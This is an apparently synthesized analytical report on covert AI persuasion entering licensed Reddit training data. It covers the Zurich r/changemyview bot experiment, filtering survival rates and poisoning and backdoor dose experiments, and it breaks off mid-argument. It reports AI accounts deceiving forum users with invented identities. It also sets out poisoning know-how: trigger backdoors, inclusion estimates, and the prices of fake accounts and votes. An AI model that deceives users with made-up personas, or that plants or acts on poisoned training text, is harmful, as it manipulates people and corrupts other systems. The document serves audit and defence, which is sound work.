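# Covert AI-written persuasion in licensed training data and its effect on model values

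## How licensed forum posts become training data

Covert AI persuasion is AI-written text meant to change readers' views and posted as if a human had written it. Some of it appears on forums whose owners sell users' posts to AI developers for training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An argument planted to sway the readers of one thread can therefore end up in a later model's training data. Anyone who buys, sells, screens or audits such data needs to know whether this can change the opinions a model expresses or the way it treats its users.

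Suppose a language model writes a comment against rent control. Its operator posts it on Reddit from an account posing as a retired building inspector, much as University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments under invented identities in one Reddit forum. People reply and vote. Reddit then licenses the thread to an AI developer, which adds it to its training data. A year later, someone asks the finished model whether cities should cap rents. The comment, together with others like it, may have shifted the model's answer.

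### The trade in posts

More is publicly known about Reddit, a discussion site with more than 100,000 communities, than about any other seller of forum posts. By its own count, Reddit held over one billion posts and 16 billion comments at the end of 2023, and users added 7.5 million comments a day that year. Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), filed as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, includes a letter from its co-founder and chief executive, Steve Huffman. He calls the archive an "invaluable dataset" for AI training, among other uses, and stresses that the material is authentic and human-generated. He also praises Reddit for letting users stay anonymous. Buyers who pay for human conversation therefore get it from accounts that need not reveal who runs them, and an AI posing as a retired building inspector looks like any other user.

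Reddit also disclosed in the filing that it had entered licensing arrangements in January 2024 with a total contract value of $203 million and terms of two to three years, and that it expected at least $66.4 million from them that year, as Fortune (2024) reported. In February Reddit announced an agreement with Google worth $60 million a year, and a few months later a similar one with OpenAI, which CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) puts at an estimated $70 million a year. The figures for the individual deals are less certain than the total, because 404 Media traced the Google figure to a Reuters report and the OpenAI figure is an outside estimate. Some later coverage, including The Keyword's *Reddit explores new AI content-sharing deal with Google*, counts OpenAI within the $203 million, but the dates make that unlikely, because Reddit signed those contracts in January, before it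 had a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held 8.7% of Reddit at the time of the filing, according to another report in Fortune (2024).

Reddit does not report its licensing income separately. According to PPC Land, the company includes it in "other revenue", which was $36 million in the third quarter of 2025. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that other revenue was $43 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $48 million in the third. The latest figure is about 5% of Reddit's revenue, and licensing brought in at most that much. At their reported prices, the deals with Google and OpenAI would bring in about $32.5 million a quarter, or about two-thirds of the $48 million.

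The future of Reddit's deal with Google is uncertain. Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025) described early negotiations in September 2025. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access to its content for AI, and Reddit's shares fell 9%. Quartz (2026) wrote that the agreement was ending soon and that the companies were discussing a renewal. Reddit earns its money from advertising on its site, and it complains that fewer people click through because Google's AI summaries answer their questions on the results page. Its executives reportedly want Google to pay by usage instead of a flat fee, according to The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*. Publicly, Reddit said only that it would do "what's best for Reddit", according to EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google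 content licensing deal*. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported that the company presented its quarterly results on July 30 without a new agreement, that Huffman declined to comment on the status of any, and that the shares fell 21% the next day. No decision appears to have become public since. Ending the contract would stop new posts from reaching Google by this route, but it would not by itself remove old posts from models that Google has already trained.

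Like Reddit, the blogging platforms Tumblr and WordPress are among the businesses that have agreed to license their libraries for training language models, according to The Information.

### Feed and crawl

The rent-control comment can reach a developer through a licensed feed or a web crawl. A licensed feed contains posts and their metadata, such as the account name and time of posting, which a platform supplies under contract. In a web crawl, a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages.

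For someone who later wants to find covert persuasion, the main difference between a licensed feed and a web crawl is provenance, the record of which account posted a text, when, by what method, and what moderators did with it afterwards. The platform holds most of that record and can include it in the feed. A crawler copies only what the page displays at the time of the crawl, so if moderators remove a comment a week later, the crawled copy doesn't change.

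Reddit has been restricting crawlers' access to its posts. From about late June 2024, its robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, barred all crawlers from the whole site, apparently with an exception for Google (Willison, 2024). Obeying the file is voluntary. Reddit also sued the AI developer Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had scraped the site more than a hundred thousand times after saying it would stop, and by August 2025 it had blocked the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from most of Reddit's pages, as CJR reported. Late in 2026 it planned to test showing posts only to logged-in users, partly to keep AI companies from scraping them, according to *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026). The better these measures work, the more AI developers depend on contracts for new Reddit posts, though copies that crawlers made earlier remain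 in circulation.

### Extraction and filtering

A saved web page contains menus, scripts and advertisements, so a developer first runs a program that extracts the readable text. Filters then remove most of what is left. Simple rules drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. A language detector may keep only English pages, a small classifier scores each page for quality, and a deduplication step removes copies.

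Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed comments through these steps. They copied real pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release, replaced the comments in the copies with planted ones, and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training collection. About 72% of the planted comments survived text extraction. The rules then kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, leaving about 5.5%. Pages with their original comments passed at 7.2%, a difference the team did not regard as significant. Similar rates are what one would expect, because the filters score each page as a whole. They don't take into account who wrote a comment, and a fluent argument against rent control doesn't lower the page's score.

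A page that appears in a crawl may therefore never reach a training set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) gives a small example with pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. Common Crawl captured 53 pages of one such maze across four crawls in 2025. Two of those crawls held 36 maze pages in their raw form, but when the researchers searched the versions of the same two crawls in FineWeb, a released training collection, they found one.

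These survival rates are for crawled pages and should not be applied to a licensed feed. A feed delivers posts already separated from menus and advertisements, which avoids most of the loss in extraction, and the developer can filter each post or thread on its own. The rates may not hold for other crawls either, because they come from a single open pipeline, and Graf and colleagues caution that the large laboratories may crawl and filter differently.

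Some developers also have a language model rewrite the collected text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the odd strings that some attacks rely on, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change beliefs came through with their meaning intact.

### Three stages of training

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The comment about rent control might come to a hundred of them. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the training program computes the loss

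L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next and the sum runs over all T tokens. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the loss falls. Each pass over the comment makes its wording, and wording like it, slightly more probable.

The formula has no term for who wrote the text or whether it is true, so a sentence from a real building inspector and the same sentence from a bot produce the same adjustment. But if the comment always appears beside a forum name and a run of replies, the model may mostly learn that people in such forums argue this way, rather than that rent control fails. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and can write a tenant's case as readily as a landlord's.

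Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses a smaller, selected dataset, so a post selected for it makes up a larger share of the data than it would in pretraining. To use round numbers for illustration, a million tokens of covert persuasion would make up one part in ten million of a ten-trillion-token pretraining run, but one part in a hundred thousand of a hundred-billion-token midtraining run. When the text is planted, researchers call its share of the training tokens the poison rate.

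Post-training covers the later stages that turn the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on example answers, and then on preference data, which record which of two answers a person or another model judged better. Post-training can weaken a leaning that the model picked up in pretraining, as Graf and colleagues found in their experiments. Forum posts could also enter during post-training, since a thread with votes is already a question with ranked answers. News accounts of the Reddit contracts describe training in general and do not name a stage, so a buyer or auditor who wants to know how much a given post counted would have to ask the developer.

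### Training and live search

A chatbot can also repeat the comment without having been trained on it. Many assistants search the web while they answer, copy passages from the results into the model's input, and have the model summarise them. The passage affects that one answer but doesn't change the model's parameters. If Reddit deletes the comment and the search index is updated, the comment stops affecting answers. A model trained on the comment keeps whatever it learned, with or without a search tool, until its developer retrains or replaces it.

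Reddit's contracts allow AI companies both to train models on its discussions and to display those discussions in products such as ChatGPT and AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results, according to The Keyword, which was relaying Bloomberg. Between August 2024 and June 2025, AI Overviews and the search assistant Perplexity cited Reddit more than any other domain, and ChatGPT cited it second most, according to figures from the analytics firm Profound that CJR published.

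People often confuse what a model learned in training with what it finds through live search. The AI Overview that recommended glue in a pizza recipe probably got the idea from live search, because AI Overviews draws on pages that the search engine retrieves. CJR nevertheless mentions it as a hazard of Reddit's place in training data. A rough way to check is to turn search off and ask the model the same question many times in different words. Only a leaning that persists can be evidence about training, and it may still have come from texts other than the forum posts.

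### Stances, dispositions and values

A stance is a model's consistent tendency to favour one side of a particular question. A model has a stance against rent control, for example, if it leans that way across many phrasings of the question, not just in one answer. Graf and colleagues measured something similar with pairs of brands, such as Citroën and Renault. They gave the model a question and two answers, identical except that the brand names were swapped, and recorded which answer the model rated as more probable. A model with no preference would favour each brand about half the time.

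A disposition, such as a habit of deceiving users or of arguing with those who did not ask for an argument, shows across many subjects. The rent-control comment could affect either a model's stance or its disposition. It argues against one policy using a life story invented to win over a stranger, and a model might in principle learn the argument without the manner, or the reverse. Evidence that a model's stance changed is therefore not evidence that its disposition did. "Values" is a loose word for stances and dispositions together, and applying it to a model does not imply that the model believes or wants anything.

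### Poisoning, accident and backdoors

Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attackers Graf and colleagues consider want either to reach a future model's users through it or to make the model itself worse. The operator of the fake building inspector wants to persuade the people in the thread and may have no plan to influence a model. The comment enters training only because Reddit sells threads. CJR describes a kind of marketing that falls between these cases, in which brands flood Reddit threads with AI-generated posts to improve their own visibility.

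The loss function treats covert posts alike whatever their writers intended, but the intention affects what gets posted. Someone aiming at models can choose sites that crawlers visit, repeat one claim in many wordings and test the text against public filters beforehand. Someone aiming at people will pick busy threads and adapt each comment to the person it answers, so the posts may argue for different views. Experiments with deliberate poisoning show how a given amount of consistent text can affect a model, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of scattered posts from campaigns aimed at people.

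Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A general shift in the model's views, such as a bias against rent control, needs no trigger, but it probably takes more text. Hardly any other training text contains a backdoor's trigger, so a few planted documents can determine how the model responds to it. Rent control is discussed on many human-written pages, which also influence the model's answers. The number of documents needed for a backdoor is therefore a poor guide to the number of comments needed to change a stance.

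## Finding out what covert AI persuasion a platform holds

The best-documented case of covert AI persuasion on Reddit became public because the people who ran it reported it themselves. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum (subreddit) with almost four million members. People there state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards its writer a "delta", which leaves a public record of the arguments that worked.

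### The Zurich experiment

The team described its method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract written while the experiment was still running. Software collected new posts, skipped any that required knowledge of events after 2023, and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B received only the post. In the personalised condition, the same models also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a GPT-4o model that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

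The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. The researchers say they reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The table shows how often the comments won deltas, and where each condition's average would rank among people who had posted at least 30 comments in the forum during the previous year. "Experts" are the people in that group who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

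| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile, all users | Percentile, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% | – | – |

These rates come from 478 posts. The team had commented on 1,061 but left out the 583 whose threads later disappeared. The rates could be too high or too low if posters delete threads more often when the argument goes badly for them or when they are tired of it. The personalised and generic intervals overlap almost completely, so the experiment provides no evidence that profiling the reader helped.

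The comparison with human commenters has another weakness. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a planned prompt that forbade the models to lie about facts and real events but let them make up a persona and past experiences. As he points out, the results may show that inventing a life story makes debaters more persuasive, whether or not a machine does the writing.

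The totals that news reports repeat most often, 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, come from The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, not from the abstract. The forum's moderators gave a similar figure of about 1,700 comments, according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. But 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is a success rate of 7.7%, about half the average of the three conditions in the table, probably because the totals and the table cover different sets of comments. There were 1.7 comments for each of the 1,061 posts, which suggests that the bots also wrote follow-up replies, and the totals presumably include comments in threads that the analysis left out. It would therefore be wrong to apply the 18% rate to all 1,783 comments.

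### Invented lives and scattered opinions

The accounts posed as invented people, including a male survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that one account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder, another claimed to have been a surrogate mother when it argued against a ban on paid surrogacy, and others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterinarians. Willison highlighted a comment about an invented Hispanic wife whose relatives had nearly all immigrated legally and favoured tight border control.

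The accounts' methods were much more alike than their opinions. Under the forum's rules, every direct reply to a post must challenge some part of it, so the accounts argued against whatever each poster believed. One blamed the West for the war in Ukraine, and another supported the death penalty for drunk drivers who cause fatal accidents. Training a model on all these comments would put little consistent pressure on it towards one side of any question, but would repeatedly show it made-up biographies used to support an argument. If the model learned anything general, it seems more likely to be a disposition to argue this way than a position on any issue.

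### What Reddit caught

According to Ho, the researchers told the forum that they had started with 34 accounts, 21 of which were shadow-banned within two weeks. Shadow-banned users can still post, but other people no longer see their posts. The remaining 13 accounts made about 10 to 15 posts a day, compared with 7,000 in the whole forum. Over four months that is 1,200 to 1,800 posts, so the daily figure must cover all 13 accounts together.

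Reddit made two statements about what it knew, and both can be true. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports a spokesperson's statement that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that Reddit had not known of the experiment until it was over. Twenty-one of 34 accounts is most of them, and a filter can block an account for suspicious behaviour without anyone at the company learning its purpose.

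The 21 blocked accounts made up 62% of the total, but the 13 survivors wrote most of the comments that people read, because they had months to post visibly and the blocked accounts had at most two weeks. The survivors also collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. The researchers report in their abstract that no user ever raised the concern that an AI had written the comments, though some readers may have had doubts that they kept to themselves. A search of user complaints would therefore have found none of these comments, even though the forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI text.

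### What happened to the comments

The researchers wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, and the moderators told the forum on April 26, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments. Lee announced that Reddit had removed the accounts and all the AI-generated content and was making formal legal demands of the university. The university's ethics commission had already issued the lead researcher a formal warning, but it judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication, Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the dataset.

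Many of the AI-generated comments from the Reddit experiment were gone from the site, but readers could still see some in an archive saved by 404 Media, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. *How Far Did They Go?* used a released collection of 1,532 comments, about 86% of the reported total.

It is not known whether AI developers have copies of the comments. Google and OpenAI had contracts with Reddit throughout the experiment. If their feeds carried new posts from r/changemyview in real time, both companies would have received the comments weeks or months before Reddit took them down. There appears to be no public evidence that any licensee received the comments, that the comments were withheld from licensees, that Reddit told licensees which ones to delete, or that anyone deleted them.

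### Persuading people and changing a model

The Zurich team used models that are now about two years old. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, report that newer models beat champion debaters at changing minds and were almost three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Anyone who wants to sway a forum today can therefore use better tools than the Zurich researchers had.

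However, text that persuades people does not necessarily change a model. A reader may be persuaded because the commenter seems to have lived through the subject, or because the reply addresses the exact point they raised. The training loss measures neither, and a model already assigns fairly high probability to a fluent reply in the forum's usual style, so one such reply probably changes little. A clumsy advertisement that makes the same claim on a thousand pages might change the model's answers more, even if it persuades nobody.

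Persuasiveness can matter indirectly, by affecting which comments are selected for training. A developer who chooses forum replies by votes or deltas, for midtraining or post-training, would pick the bots' comments ahead of most human ones. The Zurich team selected comments this way to train its community-aligned model. Anyone who repeats the procedure on a copy of the forum that includes early 2025 could train on the bots' successful comments, believing that people wrote them.

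### Recommendations planted for chatbots

Companies have a commercial reason to post under false identities, because chatbots may repeat what they post. Marketers call writing material for chatbots to repeat "generative engine optimisation" or "answer engine optimisation". Reddit attracts them because chatbots cite it more than almost any other site. *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (Axios, 2025) includes data from the analytics firm Profound in which Reddit still made up only 6.3% of Perplexity's citations and 1.2% of ChatGPT's.

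The moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy in May 2026. They said that companies selling these products were using the forum to get mentioned in AI answers (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). They complained separately about a flood of AI-written material. Human copywriters surely write some planted recommendations, so counting marketing posts does not measure how much covert AI persuasion a platform holds.

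Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM sells this kind of work, said in The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) that ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's posts within a day. That is too fast for training, so the posts must have come through live search. Marketers of this sort are aiming at search, but their posts also end up in training data. Reddit has since removed some of the agency's posts, and Ahmed responds by publishing new ones so that there is always something to cite.

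Visibility is cheap. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) collected sellers' advertised prices on November 2, 2026:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One upvote | $0.02 |
| One comment from an older account | $0.20 |
| One new account | $0.09 |
| One account registered in 2022 | $0.56 |
| One post from an account with some reputation | $15 |

Novaknown estimates that about 40 cents' worth of votes lifts a planted post into the range that chatbots tend to quote. At 20 cents per comment, buying as many comments as the Zurich bots wrote would cost about $360. Advertised prices don't show whether the votes arrive or last, and Reddit reports removing nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). The fake votes that survive are also a nuisance for data buyers, because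 vote counts are one of the few signs of quality that come with a post.

### Reddit's countermeasures in 2026

On March 25, 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Huffman, announced a new policy on bots, which PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes. Automated accounts that follow the rules get an "[App]" label, and Reddit continues to remove harmful ones at its long-standing average of 100,000 accounts a day. If Reddit suspects that an account is automated, it may ask for proof that a person is behind it and may restrict the account if none comes. Huffman said such requests would be rare. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, the first methods are Face ID and passkeys, login keys that a person unlocks on their own device.

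The policy would probably not have stopped the Zurich accounts that survived. Reddit would have had to suspect them before checking them, and Novaknown argues that they would have passed the check because each had a researcher behind it. Passkeys make passing easier still, because they show that somebody performed a physical action but not that 13 accounts belong to 13 people. World ID, an iris-scanning service that Reddit is considering, is meant to tell individuals apart.

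Huffman also declined to restrict AI-written text across the site. He wants to be sure a human holds each account, whatever tools that person writes with, and lets each forum set stricter rules. But Reddit's lawyers said the Zurich experiment broke the user agreement, and a moderator cited the rule against deceptive impersonation. Reddit may therefore have filed removed posts containing covert AI persuasion under spam, impersonation or a forum's own ban on AI text. A buyer who asks only for posts removed as "AI-generated" will miss many of them.

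Reddit now uses language models to detect stealth marketing by looking for coordinated accounts and artificial enthusiasm. In July it announced that its systems had caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, equal to about 0.3% of the 7.5 million comments users wrote each day in 2023. It also said that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in a year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, read the company's figures as a sign of much more inauthentic activity. Reddit attributed the rise in detected spam to better tools, according to The Star. The published figures can't show which explanation is right, because detected spam would rise in either case.

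### Why known cases give a lower bound

The same difficulty affects every count of known cases. If a platform holds N covert posts and people discover a share d of them, the number on public record is K = d × N. Nobody outside the platform knows d, and the platform may not know it either, so K is only a lower bound on N.

d is probably low for the posts that matter most to a buyer. The Zurich comments are on record because the researchers confessed, which a marketing agency or a government has no reason to do. Outsiders have found other operations. In December 2019, Reddit banned 61 accounts tied to a Russian campaign after the research firm Graphika supplied information about it. Reddit did better with the 944 accounts it linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2018. It had already removed 145 of the 282 that had earned any karma. Both cases predate capable language models. Novaknown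 found no report of Reddit taking down an influence operation between 2024 and 2026. Either there was little to find, or Reddit didn't disclose what it found, or it missed the operations.

Moderation may also remove bots that disclose they are AI and leave concealed ones in place. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI agent that fact-checked YouTube videos and argued with viewers in the comments, from an account whose profile identified it as an AI. YouTube removed many of the agent's first comments, and the researchers suspected that links, or the disclosure that it was a bot, had set off the spam filter.

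Running an AI-text detector over a whole site doesn't show what covert AI persuasion it holds. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied detectors to 223,775 comments from 149 communities and found that machine-written comments had not built up faster in forums where people seek information than in comparison forums. That is some evidence against bots having overrun the answers people get there, but the comparison gives no total for either group. The main detector was reliable only for comments written by GPT-4o. Detectors also make errors and can't show whether a text was meant to persuade.

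A buyer can sometimes estimate how many covert posts went undetected by comparing two independent searches. Suppose the platform's filters flag 600 covert posts in a sample, a separate human audit flags 200, and 120 are on both lists. The filters then found 120 of the audit's 200 posts, or 60%. If they found 60% of all covert posts, the sample holds about 600 / 0.6 = 1,000 of them, although the two searches together found only 680. Biologists use the same method, called mark and recapture, to count animals. It assumes that the flags are correct and that a post missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. The second assumption will usually fail because both searches miss skilfully written posts, so the estimate is probably too low.

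### What to ask the platform

Reddit keeps far more about each post than it displays. In *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals*, lyra (2026) describes a fault about five years earlier that exposed the notes of Reddit's spam filter to a volunteer moderator. An example entry gives the reason for removal, a spam score, the account's age and karma, the number of user reports, and the software that submitted the comment. Reddit's systems will have changed since then, and some of these details are too personal to hand over. But the entry shows that a platform can record why it removed something, and a buyer can reasonably ask for that much. The main things to request are:

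- Removals by reason, forum and month, with the dates of posting and removal. The platform should list removals by moderators separately, since they made more than 52% of Reddit's removals in the second half of 2025. Moderators are not always neutral: Ahmed said that some of the agency's clients had created subreddits of their own and moderated them.
- Takedowns of account networks, with how the platform learned of each one, and every post by the accounts involved, including those that nobody removed individually.
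- Experiments that researchers have disclosed to the platform or to moderators, whether or not they are public. The r/changemyview moderators knew about the Zurich experiment for 40 days before their members did.
- Whether the feed includes posts from shadow-banned accounts, and whether the platform corrects vote counts after it removes fake votes.
- Whether the platform tells licensees about removals that happen after delivery, and how soon.

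The moderators published the names of the accounts used in the Zurich experiment, and much of the text those accounts posted survives in the released collection. A developer with r/changemyview data from those months can search it for the names and the text, then ask Reddit when, if ever, it sent a notice to delete the comments.

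## Estimating how many posts reach training and whether that is enough

In the Zurich experiment, bots posted 1,783 covert comments on Reddit. Filters discard some posts before training, so a developer cannot tell from that count alone how many its model trained on, and those that remain may be too few to have any effect. Estimating how many get through is mostly multiplication. Deciding whether they are enough is harder, because researchers have measured doses both as a number of documents and as a share of the training text, and for a large model the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

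### From web page to training set

Graf and colleagues call their estimate HALFLIFE. It gives the chance that text which an outsider tries to add to a random web page ends up in a training set:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Each probability assumes that the text has passed the step before.

- P(injectable) is the chance that the page takes text from outsiders. The team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them.
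- P(captured) is the chance that the comment survives text extraction, which was 71.9% for the team's planted comments. These were question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words.
- P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the rule-based, English and quality filters, which was 5.5%.

The result is about 0.13%, or one page in 750. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured terms multiply to the lower figure.

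The 3.4% is probably too high for an outsider who wants to post freely, because it includes pages that show comments but don't accept new ones. In a larger count of comment software by the same team, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had a form that didn't require an account. Using only those pages would cut the estimate to about 0.03%. Some sites also block bots in ways that can't be seen from a saved page. WordPress ran on 85% of the pages with comments, while the forum programs phpBB and vBulletin together ran on less than 1%, so HALFLIFE mostly describes comments under blog posts.

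Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of the Dolma 3 training collection, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison is loose because the first percentage is of crawled pages and the second is of documents left after filtering. HALFLIFE estimates how many documents contain planted text, so a long article with one planted 40-word comment counts as a whole planted document. The planted share of documents can therefore be far larger than the planted share of the tokens that a model learns from.

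The team had a language model revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly. This is consistent with filters that score whole pages. Where the text is placed matters much more than how it is worded. The team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots on crawled pages, so automated advertising has an inclusion probability close to zero.

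HALFLIFE does not account for developers who rewrite web text before training on it. In the team's rewriting test, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased 300 documents in the style of Wikipedia. Of the paraphrases, 65.3% kept the planted claim and 34.3% kept the question-and-answer layout. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, the 0.13% figure would therefore fall by about a third, to 0.09%. Rewriting also removes signs that a claim began as a stranger's comment, since the paraphrase reads like an encyclopaedia.

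### The same estimate for a licensed feed

In a licensed feed, the first two HALFLIFE terms approach 1. Every item is text that a user has already managed to post, and the platform supplies it without a surrounding web page. The filters still apply, and a new question arises, which is whether the platform delivered the post at all:

P(include) = P(delivered) × P(not filtered)

P(delivered) depends on facts a buyer can ask about, such as whether the feed includes posts from shadow-banned accounts and whether moderators usually act before or after delivery. If Reddit's feeds exclude shadow-banned accounts, nearly all the Zurich comments that reached a licensee came from the 13 accounts that were not shadow-banned.

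With the same 5.5% pass rate, a delivered post would be about 41 times as likely to reach training as text aimed at a random web page. Most of that gap arises because only 3.4% of pages have comments, so a developer tracing an existing comment should leave out the 3.4%. Once a crawler has saved the page, the comment has a 4.0% chance of reaching training (0.719 × 0.055), compared with 5.5% for the same comment in a feed.

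The filters are likely to make the larger difference. A developer that has paid for posts has a reason to keep a larger share of them than of random web pages. Much of the loss in the crawl also came from the English filter, which would remove little from r/changemyview. Without that filter, the pass rate rises from 5.5% to 13.6%. A developer that filters lightly could keep nearly all the posts. Only the developer can narrow this range, by running a month of the feed through its own filters and counting the posts that remain.

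### A fixed number of documents

The best evidence for counting documents comes from experiments on backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained half of them, including all the largest, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The largest models were therefore trained on 260 billion tokens each. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that a model with a working backdoor would produce gibberish after the trigger.

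The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged, and the successful backdoors raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. This 22-fold drop in share did not weaken the effect.

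At 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of clean text grows with model size, so larger models might simply have learned more from each document. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, and the number of planted documents still determined the outcome. They found the same for a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The number of planted examples also determined the outcome in post-training, even as the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

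Souly and colleagues measured the figure of 250 for one simple backdoor behaviour, before any post-training. They did not test whether planted text can change a model's beliefs. Their backdoor did not survive the post-training they tried, and they leave open whether such backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

A harder behaviour seems to need much more planted text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to four billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then put them through full post-training as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted documents linked a trigger to an attacker's command. With 2,500 of these documents, or 0.0005% of the training tokens, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as much planted text (0.1% of tokens),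 it did so on 20%. The results below 0.1% are too noisy to rank, because the team made only one run at each of those rates and the run at 0.01% scored 0.8%, lower than the run at 0.0005%. The 2,500 documents had barely any effect, although they held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that worked for Souly and colleagues.

Document length also matters when applying the 250-document figure to comments. Graf and colleagues use 250 pages as a target and estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages to reach it. But the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a 37.5-word comment has about 50. One comment on each of 250 pages would total about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the amount that worked in the experiment.

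### A share of the training text

Experiments on stances usually set the dose as a share of the training data. Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences at 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of training tokens, and even the lowest rate shifted their base models' preferences. Smaller doses might also work, but nobody appears to have tested them for a stance.

The doses were set as shares of the training data, but the results fit a count of planted tokens at least as well. A 65-million-parameter model with planted text at 0.01% of its training data was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% was trained on about 284,000. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, although the shares differed tenfold. Larger models may learn more from each planted token, which would offset the lower share. Even so, the comparison weakens the case for dismissing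 a small dose based on its share alone.

### Why an opinion may dilute when a trigger does not

There is an argument for expecting the count to matter for a rare trigger and the share to matter for a contested opinion. It is an argument and not an experimental result. Suppose a training set contains n clean passages on a question, half on each side, and someone plants k passages on one side. A model that reproduced the balance of its training text would favour the planted side with probability

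p = (n/2 + k) / (n + k).

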